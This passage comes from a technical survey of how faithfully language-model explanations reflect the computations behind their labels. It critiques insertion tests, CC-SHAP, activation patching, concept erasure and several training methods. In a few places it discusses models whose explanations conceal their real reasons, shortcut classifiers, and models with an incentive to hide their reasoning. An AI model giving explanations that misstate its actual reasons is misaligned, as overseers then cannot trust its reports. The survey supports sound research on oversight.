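Siegel and colleagues prove that the original test gives a perfect score to a model that picks labels at random and repeats its input as the explanation. They also prove that if mentions are statistically independent of what changed the label, the correlations approach 0 and F-AUROC approaches 0.5 as the data grow. However, a bare list of the influential words could still get full marks on any of these measures without explaining how those words led to the label.

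### Testing the tests

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested several faithfulness measures in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, using explanations whose faithfulness they could control. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that Rihanna is a researcher in one copy and a lawyer in the other. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that fits one copy is therefore unfaithful to the other, and a good measure should give it a lower score for that other copy.

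The counterfactual test with random insertions never succeeded in choosing between two explanations of the same answer, on any of four tasks with either of two models. Ties counted as failures, which is a harsh rule for a test that only passes or fails each explanation. The explanations were also written in advance, so a randomly inserted word would rarely appear in either of them. The result shows that the test can't make this choice, but it may still be useful for comparing models.

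Zaman and Srivastava also turned four yes-or-no tests of step-by-step reasoning into graded scores, and the graded versions did better on every task. That supports measuring degrees of change, as the CCT does, although the study did not include the CCT. But most of the graded scores favoured the faithful explanation only 43 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Are larger models more faithful?

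The largest study of model size, by Siegel and colleagues (2025), covers 75 models from 13 families. Of these, 41 are instruction-tuned, and the publicly known sizes range from 500 million to 110 billion parameters. The researchers generated random insertions and kept only the 5 percent that a language model rated most natural, because many in the top 20 percent still read very oddly. They then tested 20,000 insertions on each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE.

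Within each family, larger instruction-tuned models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the measures also rose with task accuracy, F-AUROC most consistently.

This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have more insight into their own workings. A more capable model is more likely to change its label for a sensible reason, and a sensible explanation will then mention that reason. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B changed its label from "neutral" to "contradiction" when a hypothesis about a teacher who wants her class to enjoy a field trip became one about the class "exultantly" enjoying it. Anyone who saw the new pair and its label could have explained, as the model did, that the teacher was telling the students to be quiet, which conflicts with exultant enjoyment.

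Siegel and colleagues found that explanations from base models imitating human ones were about as faithful as those instruction-tuned models gave in their own way. Which kind was more faithful depended on the dataset. The human explanations can't contain information about the models. But for an accurate model on a common-sense task, Siegel and colleagues point out, the most plausible reason and the true one may be the same. They expect harder cases when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons, which these datasets don't test.

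Another kind of test shows a similar trend. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) prompted ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews and e-SNLI pairs just enough to change the models' own predictions. The correlation between a model's size and how often its edits changed its prediction was 0.87, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. But a larger model may succeed because it is better at writing a clearly negative review, even if it can't identify what determined its original label.

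The same study shows that a prompt can make explanations look better without making them more faithful. When the researchers had models name the key evidence before editing it, the edits overlapped more with the passages human annotators had highlighted but changed the models' predictions less often.

Other studies found weaker trends or none. Parcalabescu and Frank saw no relation between model size and test results among models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, though with 100 examples per task they could not rule one out. They also argue that all such tests measure only self-consistency. When Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help an observer predict a model's behavior, scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among the Gemma 3 models, but showed no clear trend among the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. They also cite Matton and colleagues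 as showing that faithfulness falls with size, but those results come from only three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the developers have not published the models' sizes.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that faithfulness improves with size only up to a modest level of ability. If so, much of the conflict would disappear. Many of the models that Siegel and colleagues tested are small, and some of the smallest could not produce answers in the required format. The improvement from these models to competent ones would produce a strong trend even if the best current models were equally faithful.

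## Do the label and the explanation come from the same computation?

WT5 uses one network to write both the label and the explanation, but the two may come from different computations within it. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network trained to classify and to imitate human explanations could learn to do both well without using shared information. The shortcut classifier, which outputs "contradiction" whenever the input contains "sleeping", would be an extreme case if one part of the network detected that word and another part wrote the explanation about chopping wood.

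When a language model writes an explanation, it can draw on the internal states it computed while reading the input and writing the label, but its training doesn't force it to use the states that determined the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that a model has no access to the process that generated its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to come from real introspection. This is probably too strong, because the model can use its earlier internal states.

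### Adding noise to the input

Besides their pipeline experiments, Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether a model's labels and explanations are linked. They ran both on T5-Base models that write the label first, as WT5 does.

The first test, robustness equivalence, measures whether the label and the explanation break down at the same noise level. The network represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added random noise with a mean of zero to these numbers and gradually increased its variance. If either the labels or the explanations broke down while the other stayed good, the two could not be closely linked.

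They counted how many labels changed and how many were still correct. To measure the quality of the explanations, they used two other T5 models that predict the gold label, one from the input and the explanation and one from the input alone. The score is the first model's accuracy minus the second's.

On the first version of CoS-E, label accuracy dropped most between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. The outputs for the question about eating a hamburger with friends show the change.

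| Variance | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | have fun | "having fun is the only thing" they are trying to do |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | have fun | "having fun is the only thing people are trying to do while eating […]" |
| 20 | none, only fragments of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 30 | none | "a indigestion:", repeated |

Wiegreffe and colleagues found the same pattern on e-SNLI and the later version of CoS-E, and concluded that labels and explanations are strongly associated in these models. But two separate processes that read the same input could also fail together once noise makes that input unreadable. At a variance of 20, the model often can't produce the marker between the label and the explanation. The researchers count the label as wrong when this happens, so accuracy eventually falls to zero instead of to chance.

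The label can also affect the explanation simply because it comes first in the text. When the model was asked where a man would install air conditioning to watch a game, it answered "house" at low noise and explained that a house is the only place that would have air conditioning. At a noise level of 20, it switched to "movie theatre" and gave a nonsensical reason for that answer. A network that had learned only to justify the preceding word would do the same.

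The quality score also links the two results, because it measures whether an explanation points to the gold label. If noise makes the model choose a wrong label, the score falls even if the model explains that label well. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from wrong labels as well as from poor explanations.

A model can even pass with an explanation that gives no reason. Another question asks what a computer might cause for someone who uses it to talk to their granddaughter. The model wrongly answered "stress" and explained, "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter." Apart from slight rewording, both outputs stayed the same up to a variance of 15, and both failed at 20.

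### Masking the words that matter

The second test, feature importance agreement, measures whether the label and the explanation depend on the same input words. It starts from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in the input would change the output. The importance of input token *i* is

*a*(*x*ᵢ) = Σₖ ‖∂ℓₖ / ∂*x*ᵢ‖₁

where *x*ᵢ is the token's embedding and ℓₖ is the score the network gives to the *k*th token it writes. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values, so a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) counts as 0.8. Summing over the label's tokens gives each input word's importance for the label, and summing over the explanation's tokens gives its importance for the explanation.

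The researchers then masked the most important 10, 20 or 30 percent of the tokens in every training and test example, trained a new model on the masked data, and compared it with a model trained with random tokens masked. They first checked that masking the tokens most important for the label reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, and that the same held for explanations.

They then tested whether masking the words most important for one output affected the other. Masking the words most important for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the words most important for the label. Masking the words most important for the label likewise made explanations worse. Both results held on all three datasets.

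Passing the test shows that the label and explanation depend on overlapping parts of the input more than chance would predict. This is easy to achieve, and even the shortcut classifier would probably pass, because it uses "sleeping" both to choose the label and to write about a man who is asleep. The damage also appears in newly trained models, so it partly reflects which words are useful for the task, regardless of how the original model used them.

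Wiegreffe and colleagues say both properties are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so failing a test would be more informative than passing one. Parcalabescu and Frank were surprised that the models passed, and suggest that loosely defined thresholds and poorly justified design choices may be the reason.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that no existing test of explanations, including the word-insertion tests, measures faithfulness. Most tests change the input and check whether the model's outputs still agree with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency and compare it to a suspect keeping a story straight under questioning.

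Consistent labels and explanations could come from separate processes with no shared weights, or from a model whose explanations conceal the real basis for its labels. The researchers would prefer a test more like a lie detector, which measures signs that a suspect can't easily control. But they admit that nobody knows, even with full access to a network, how far the computations behind a label and its explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

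As evidence, they ran existing tests on the same models and data. On e-SNLI, between 1 and 65 percent of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. The tests therefore aren't interchangeable, though some of the spread may come from how strict each one is. The comparison also can't rule out that one of them measures faithfulness well, because there are no known correct answers to check the tests against.

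### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the label and to the explanation. It measures these contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that here divides the probability of an output token among the input tokens. The method masks many subsets of the input and averages how much the probability rises when a given token is present. An input of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, so the researchers sample 41.

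If φⱼ is the Shapley value of input token *j*, its contribution ratio is

*r*ⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

A positive ratio means the token makes the output more likely, and a negative one means it makes the output less likely. The researchers average the ratios over all the tokens of the label, and separately over all the tokens of the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages, *c* for the label and *e* for the explanation:

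CC-SHAP = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*e*ⱼ / (√Σⱼ *c*ⱼ² × √Σⱼ *e*ⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposites. In this invented example, two classifiers give the same label and explanation for the wood-chopping pair, and only three words contribute.

| Word | Label, shortcut classifier | Label, other classifier | Explanation, both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
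| sleeping | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| chopping | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| wood | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The shortcut classifier scores 0.4 / (1 × 0.6), or 0.67, and the other scores 0.97. CC-SHAP therefore ranks them correctly, but 0.67 would not look suspicious by itself.

Parcalabescu and Frank computed CC-SHAP for their 11 models on five tasks. The table gives average CC-SHAP for explanations written after the answer, first for the base model and then for the version trained to follow instructions or chat. GPT-2 has only a base version. The last task is working out what a pronoun refers to.

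| Model | e-SNLI | ComVE | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 → 0.13 | −0.04 → −0.03 | −0.05 → 0.10 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 → 0.15 | −0.04 → 0.02 | −0.03 → 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 → 0.18 | −0.09 → 0.11 | −0.19 → 0.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 → 0.16 | 0.02 → 0.12 | −0.09 → 0.08 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

The chat version scored higher on all five tasks for every model except Falcon 40B, where it scored higher on two, but no average for explanations written after the answer was above 0.26. A low score could mean that the label and the explanation come from different computations, but a faithful explanation may also score low because it has to be a sentence. For example, the word "man" contributes to the wording of "A man cannot chop wood while he is asleep", even if it has no effect on the label.

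CC-SHAP agreed with the word-insertion test more often than with any other test, but the agreement was weak. On e-SNLI, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.06 to 0.12, depending on the model.

Parcalabescu and Frank also classify CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, though they consider it a step closer to the model's workings. Like word matching, it does not account for what the explanation means, so it can raise an explanation's score for a word that the explanation describes as irrelevant.

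### Does CC-SHAP pick the faithful explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava included CC-SHAP when they tested faithfulness measures on models with planted false facts. It was better than the other measures at judging explanations written after the answer, but on three of the four tasks it scored the faithful explanation higher only 47 to 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. On the fourth task, which used analogies between capital cities, it was right 90 percent of the time for one model and 35 percent for the other. Those two figures are hard to interpret because a separate check suggested that planting the facts had often failed on that task.

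The method used to compare the two lists also matters. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) covers about 428,000 explanations of 85,000 answers from two language models. Comparing the words' importance rankings separated good explanations from bad ones better than cosine similarity did. Agreement between the two lists was largely unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so developers can't use accuracy as a substitute for measuring agreement.

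Shapley values also have a weakness, because masking random subsets of words produces text unlike anything the model normally reads. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) replace them with activation patching. They run the model on the original input and on a version with a few words swapped so that the answer should change. They then copy one internal state at a time from the first run into the second and measure how much this restores the probability of the original output. Repeating this for every token and layer produces one map of which states matter for the label and another for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two maps.

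In one CoS-E question, "What kind of parents make the happiest child?", "parents" was changed to "action". Across three sizes of Gemma 2 and three datasets (CoS-E, e-SNLI and ComVE), the chat version scored higher than the base version in all nine comparisons, which fits the trend in CC-SHAP. With the 2-billion-parameter model on ComVE, the base version scored −0.06 and the chat version scored 0.44.

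As evidence for their method, Yeo and colleagues gave a model nonsensical statements and sensible versions that differed by a few words. For the sensible versions, Shapley values ranked the changed words above the rest in only 12 percent of cases, while activation patching did so in nearly 95 percent. But this comparison favours patching, because patching can only restore what the swap removed and so will nearly always point to the swapped words.

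They also computed CC-SHAP for the same models and got scores as high as 0.98, far above anything Parcalabescu and Frank reported. The two studies used different models, but such a large gap suggests that CC-SHAP also depends heavily on how researchers set it up. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

### Erasing the reasons an explanation gives

Similar maps can't show that the reasons stated in an explanation affected the label. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they did by removing those reasons from the model's internal states as it classifies news articles by topic (AGNews) and legal documents by type (Ledgar).

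First, another language model lists the concepts that the explanation cites, choosing from a fixed set for each dataset. For each concept, the researchers average the classifier's internal states over texts that contain it and subtract the average over texts that don't. The difference is a direction that represents the concept. They then subtract more and more of this direction while the classifier reads the text, and measure whether the probability of its chosen label falls. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts for which it does.

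| Model | AGNews: label accuracy | Score, right labels | Score, wrong labels | Ledgar: label accuracy | Score, right labels | Score, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 54.6% | 65.1% | 40.3% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7% | 96.0% | 92.3% | 59.7% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.9% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 58.1% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

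Explanations of correct labels usually scored higher than explanations of incorrect ones, and larger models weren't consistently better. Some unfaithful explanations cited business concepts for articles the model had labelled "world" news, or the reverse.

This is much closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by faithfulness, because it tests whether the stated reason affects the prediction inside the network. But an explanation that cites one minor influence and omits the decisive one can still score 100 percent. Related concepts may also share a direction, so erasing "business" could remove information about trade or politics. A high score means little unless erasing uncited concepts has less effect.

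The method also needs texts already labelled for each concept, and it leaves out explanations with concepts that the researchers can't detect in the internal states. It would miss any shortcut that nobody thought to list.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more evidence that similarity isn't enough. They studied step-by-step reasoning on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, rather than explanations written after a label. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal state into many separate features, to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how much the answer's probability dropped.

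Removing shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active features, but the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8 percent more likely than others in general to show an above-average effect. Some of the shared features that mattered most had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

### Is it enough to predict the classifier?

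Mayne and colleagues argue instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, because people mainly use explanations to understand how a model behaves beyond the case being explained. Established methods for explaining classifiers follow the same principle. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a complex model's predictions near a given input and uses the simple model as the explanation.

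Outsiders can use normalized simulatability gain to measure how well explanations meet this standard, even for commercial models whose weights they can't access. The metric also gives credit for useful information, while many other tests only detect failures. Mayne and colleagues expect those failures to become rarer as models improve, which would leave such tests with little to measure.

But success at prediction doesn't show that the label and the explanation come from the same computation. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, explanations from other models improved prediction about nine-tenths as much as a model's own explanations did, and another model's explanation can't have come from the computation that produced the label. Only the small remaining advantage of a model's own explanations is relevant to whether the two share a computation.

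Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how a classifier will treat similar reviews can rely on measured predictive success, at least for the kinds of review in the test. Someone checking for a hidden shortcut needs more evidence, because the result depends on which related inputs the test includes. If the classifier that relies on "sleeping" explains that a man can't chop wood while asleep, an observer will correctly predict "contradiction" when the man is cooking or driving instead. The explanation misleads the observer only when the premise describes someone who is asleep. Mayne and colleagues note that their measure is an average, which may not be enough assurance where a rare failure would be serious.

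## Can training make explanations more faithful?

Training a classifier on human explanations teaches it to write the explanations a person would write. To train it for faithfulness directly, developers would need a record of the classifier's actual reasons, and no dataset contains one.

Researchers therefore rely on measurable substitutes for faithfulness, such as whether an explanation helps an observer or which input words affected the label. Training may improve explanations only on the chosen measure. So for each method, it matters whether explanations also improved on a different measure, and whether the labels became less accurate or the explanations less plausible.

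### Rewarding explanations that help an observer

Hase and colleagues trained two T5 models together. One labels and explains, using the MT-RE or MT-RA design, and the other is an observer that tries to predict the first model's label. The explaining model keeps its usual losses for labels and human explanations, and gets a third:

explanation loss = −[α log *p*(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*) − (1 − α) log *p*(*ŷ* | *e*)], averaged over the examples

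Here *ŷ* is the predicted label, *p* is the observer's probability, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The loss falls when the observer can predict the label from the input and explanation together, and rises when the observer can predict it from the explanation alone.

Suppose α is 0.5. If an explanation only repeats the label, the observer might assign that label a probability of 0.99 with or without the input, so the terms cancel and the loss is 0. If another explanation leads to a probability of 0.9 with the input but 0.4 without it, the loss is about −0.41, which is lower and therefore better.

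Greedy decoding makes this loss hard to use. Picking the single most probable word is a discrete choice, so there is no gradient for how a small change in the weights would affect the observer. The researchers tried two solutions. One treats the choice of word as continuous when computing gradients. The other uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on the observer's probabilities, but its training was unstable.

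The table gives results for the first method. LAS (leakage-adjusted simulatability) measures how much explanations help an observer after accounting for leakage.

| Design and dataset | LAS, ordinary training | LAS, with observer | BLEU, ordinary training | BLEU, with observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE, SNLI | −15.8 | −10.1 | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| MT-RA, SNLI | 4.3 | 3.0 | 19.4 | 16.6 |
| MT-RE, CommonsenseQA | −7.1 | −6.3 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
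| MT-RA, CommonsenseQA | −1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

The leakage penalty worked, at least in part. For MT-RA on CommonsenseQA, the share of explanations that gave away the label fell from 85.6 to 75.2 percent. But only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, the gain for MT-RE on SNLI. Even that gain may be due to chance, because MT-RE's score varied by about 11 points between ordinary training runs.

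LAS is also close to the training objective, since both depend on a T5 observer's predictions. Two networks trained together can learn phrasing that helps the observer but not a person, a risk that Hase and colleagues acknowledge. BLEU fell in every case, and they report no human ratings of the new explanations. Label accuracy did not change significantly, although the largest drop was 3.4 points, on CommonsenseQA.

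*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies a newer version of the idea to step-by-step reasoning. The observer, a language model, reads the reasoning for one input and predicts the model's answer to a changed input, so giving away the original answer is less useful. The method favours changed inputs on which the model and the observer disagree about the correct answer, so that the observer has to use the reasoning instead of just solving the problem itself.

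### Having the model rewrite its explanation

A model can also revise its explanations without further training. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tested this with four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples each from ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI. The model answers, explains its answer, and rewrites the explanation three times in response to feedback. The answer stays fixed, so the revisions can't reduce accuracy.

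The feedback is either the model's own written critique or a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. To choose those words, the researchers asked the model to score each word, used its attention weights (which determine how much it draws on each word), or used integrated gradients, a method that adds up a word's gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank input to the real text.

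They then ran the counterfactual test, which inserts words into the text and checks whether the explanation mentions them when the label changes. GPT-4o wrote 20 insertions for each example. The table gives the percentage of label changes where the explanation didn't mention the inserted words, averaged over all models and datasets.

| Explanation | Inserted word not mentioned |
|---|---|
| First explanation | 54.8% |
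| Most typical of 20 sampled explanations | 49.7% |
| Rewritten after a written critique | 47.6% |
| Rewritten with words the model scored | 37.2% |
| Rewritten with words chosen by attention | 36.0% |
| Rewritten with words chosen by integrated gradients | 36.3% |

The word lists nearly give the model the answer to the test. In the earlier example of the man in a black suit, inserting "blue" changed the label to "contradiction", but the explanation cited his height. If the feedback lists "blue" among the five important words, the model only has to mention it in the explanation. That would make the explanation more useful to a reader, but it wouldn't show that the rest of the explanation describes how the model used the word.

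The explanations also got longer with each round, and a longer explanation is more likely to include any given word. Length can't account for the whole gain, because written critiques led to much longer explanations than word lists did but a smaller improvement. The researchers would need a measure that penalizes unnecessary mentions, such as the phi-CCT or Cheah and colleagues' training signal, to show whether the rewritten explanations had become more selective. Wang and Atanasova acknowledge that they used only one faithfulness test and did not measure plausibility.

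They also note that the models' own word scores worked almost as well as attention or gradients, and conclude that the models can identify what mattered to their answers. But another model might have picked the same words just by reading the question and the answer. Giving one model a word list from a different model would help distinguish the two possibilities.

### Feeding word highlights into the generator

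In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) built word importance into the network. Their system, G-TEx, starts with a T5-Large or BART-Large model trained only to predict labels. They use this model's attention weights to find important single words, pairs of words from the two parts of the input (such as the premise and the hypothesis), or pairs of phrases.

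They then treat the input as a graph in which lines connect the highlighted words. A second model, trained to write both a label and an explanation, gets an extra layer that passes information along those lines. The layer sits three-quarters of the way through the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. For comparison, the researchers tried adding a list of the important words to the end of the input.

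They tested the models with 16 random adjectives per example. In the table, an example fails if at least one adjective changed the label without appearing in the explanation. The results are for T5-Large with one of three kinds of graph layer.

| Training | e-SNLI: failures among examples whose label changed | e-SNLI: failures among all examples | ComVE: failures among examples whose label changed | ComVE: failures among all examples |
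|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.7% | 17.7% | 92.4% | 69.0% |
| Important words listed in the input | 43.6% | 14.7% | 93.3% | 68.9% |
| G-TEx, single words | 33.8% | 11.1% | 90.5% | 57.5% |
| G-TEx, word pairs | 34.3% | 11.0% | 87.5% | 76.9% |
| G-TEx, phrase pairs | 33.3% | 10.1% | 89.6% | 76.4% |

The explanations improved on e-SNLI because they mentioned the inserted word more often when it had changed the label. The ComVE results are less encouraging. When single words were inserted, failures fell by 11.5 points among all examples but by only 1.8 points among examples whose label changed.

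Dividing one figure by the other gives the share of examples whose labels changed, which was about 75 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 63 percent with G-TEx. Most of the improvement therefore came from labels becoming harder to change, which is useful but isn't a gain in faithfulness. The same is true of the drop from 70.5 to 58.3 percent with BART on ComVE, highlighted in the paper's abstract. T5's failures among all examples rose with word pairs and phrase pairs because labels changed more often.

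Yuan and colleagues describe label accuracy as better than or comparable to the baselines. T5's accuracy on e-SNLI rose from 84.5 to about 90 percent, but BART's accuracy on ECQA fell from 56.9 percent to between 44.4 and 52.7 percent with the same kind of graph layer. BART's explanations on ECQA also failed the insertion test every time, with or without G-TEx.

Explanations from G-TEx were about as plausible as those from ordinary fine-tuning. Three doctoral students rated the overall quality of 100 explanations per model from 1 to 7. On e-SNLI, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 6.28 and the versions of G-TEx averaged 6.06 to 6.37. On ECQA, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 5.53 and the versions of G-TEx averaged 5.20 to 5.63.

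Another weakness of the design is that the highlights show which words influenced the label-only model's predictions, while the explanation accompanies a label from the second model, which may have relied on other words. Training both models on the same labels probably makes them similar, but it does not ensure that they rely on the same words.

Wang and Atanasova report much lower failure rates than those of G-TEx, such as 44.4 percent against 87.2 percent on ComVE. They caution that the comparison isn't controlled, and the models and inserted words did differ. In Yuan and colleagues' results, 87.2 is the score for ordinary fine-tuning, not for G-TEx.

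### Imitating a classifier's internal states

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate network to explain it. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) built such an explainer for classifiers of images with text, such as hateful meme detectors. They did not test it on text-only classifiers, though these also have the kind of internal states the method needs.

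The classifier first converts its input into a list of numbers, and its final layers convert that list into a label. CAuSE passes the same list to GPT-2, which writes an explanation. A small network then condenses GPT-2's output into a new list, from which a copy of the classifier's final layers predicts the label again. The training loss has four parts:

- GPT-2 should write what a human annotator wrote.
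- The copy should give each label the same probability as the original.
- The copy's weights should stay close to the original's.
- The copy and the original should respond in the same way when the researchers swap some of their internal states.

To make a swap, the researchers run one input through the original layers and record the values of a random 20 percent of the neurons. They then run a second input and overwrite those neurons with the recorded values, which changes the label probabilities. They do the same to the copy, and training pushes its changed probabilities towards the original's. If two networks respond alike to many swaps, they are more likely to compute the label in the same way than if they only agree on ordinary inputs.

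To test faithfulness, the researchers change the classifier's internal representation until its label changes, then check whether the explainer's label changes to match. The score combines how often the labels match with how often GPT-2 still produces a usable output. Across all 12 combinations of four classifiers and three datasets, CAuSE scored higher than GPT-2 trained only on human explanations. For the classifier built on Qwen-VL, for example, the score rose from 55.4 to 66.0 on hateful memes and from 77.9 to 80.8 on a version of e-SNLI with pictures as premises. The researchers used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

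This score is very close to the training objective, and it measures only whether labels agree, so an explainer could get a perfect score by writing the right label followed by an invented reason. The copied layers also receive GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, summed over the text, instead of the finished explanation. Information about the classifier could therefore reach them without appearing in the words a person sees.

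The explanations also became less like human ones in most cases. BLEU fell most sharply, from 45 to 7, when the classifier FLAVA answered questions about photographs. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect some loss of this kind, since a classifier may not reason as annotators do. Two annotators rated 150 explanations of Qwen-VL's predictions on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, CAuSE scored slightly higher than imitation alone for justifying the prediction coherently (2.49 against 2.29) and slightly lower for fluency (2.79 against 3.09). The classifier's accuracy couldn't change, because its weights were frozen.

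In one case, the classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph showed a storm. CAuSE produced the explanation "yes because it is black and white", and the researchers suggest that this may reveal a shortcut. That is possible, but the classifier could equally have responded to the clouds. Running a colour version of the photograph through the classifier would help determine which.

### Training models to report what affected their decisions

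The lack of recorded reasons is less of an obstacle if researchers choose the reasons themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. One customer always chose between flats, for example, and another between refrigerators. The researchers gave each customer random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices per customer but not the weights.

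The researchers then used 50 new choices per customer to estimate the weights each model was applying, and separately asked the model to report them. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense can't account for these correlations, because the weights were random. When the original models, without this training, reported weights for the same choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

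Next, they fine-tuned each model on correct reports for half the customers and tested it on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which means the reports accounted for a little over half of the variation in the weights, up from a little over a quarter.

The gains also carried over to choices for 100 new customers, where the models had only the preferences they started with. For these choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. These preferences weren't random, so better guesses about what people usually want could account for part of the gain. The choices were also of the same kind as before, between two options with five attributes. Plunkett and colleagues did not test other kinds of decision, and they take no position on whether the models inspect their own workings.

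Researchers can also find out by experiment what affected a decision. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: B". They removed the hint, recorded whether the answer changed and to what, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the result. Before this training, the model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time, although removing the hint changed its answer on roughly half the questions.

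| Model predicting the effect of the hint on Qwen3-8B | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% |

Llama did much worse with the same training examples, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler possibility is that a copy of Qwen answers the question itself. A fully correct prediction includes the answer Qwen would give without the hint, so the copy could get that part right by repeating the original model's behaviour, without examining how the hint influenced it.

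The experiment tests the models on new questions using the same measure they were trained on. That measure is based on what happens when the hint is removed, so a plausible explanation counts only if it is correct. The outputs are short statements about one known influence, much narrower than a free-text reason for a label. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe internal features and to predict the effects of changing internal states, but they trained separately for each type of question. Their results therefore don't show whether learning to report the effect of a hint helps a model report anything else.

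*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* is closer to ordinary text classification. It uses a word-importance method to build one-word explanations that are likely to be faithful, then trains instruction-tuned models on them. Faithfulness improved on all three classification tasks and in all three styles of explanation, and training on one style helped with the others. Faithfulness also seemed to improve on longer explanations and on tasks left out of the training. However, a model trained this way could also learn the word-importance method's mistakes.

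### Do gains on one measure carry over to another?

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) tests whether training for one measure of faithfulness in step-by-step reasoning improves others. It covers two families of measures. Contextual measures change the written reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or replacing it with filler, while parametric measures concern what is stored in the model's weights.

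Training for a contextual measure improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 combinations of model, measure, training method and dataset. Training for a parametric measure improved contextual faithfulness in 24 of 30 combinations on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on another. So training usually does more than teach a model to pass one test, although these counts don't show how large the improvements were.

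These results may not apply to explanations written after the label. Cutting such an explanation short can't change a label the model has already produced, so most contextual measures would show no effect. A comparable experiment could train a WT5-style classifier to mention the words that changed its label, then test whether its explanations helped people predict its labels on new text.
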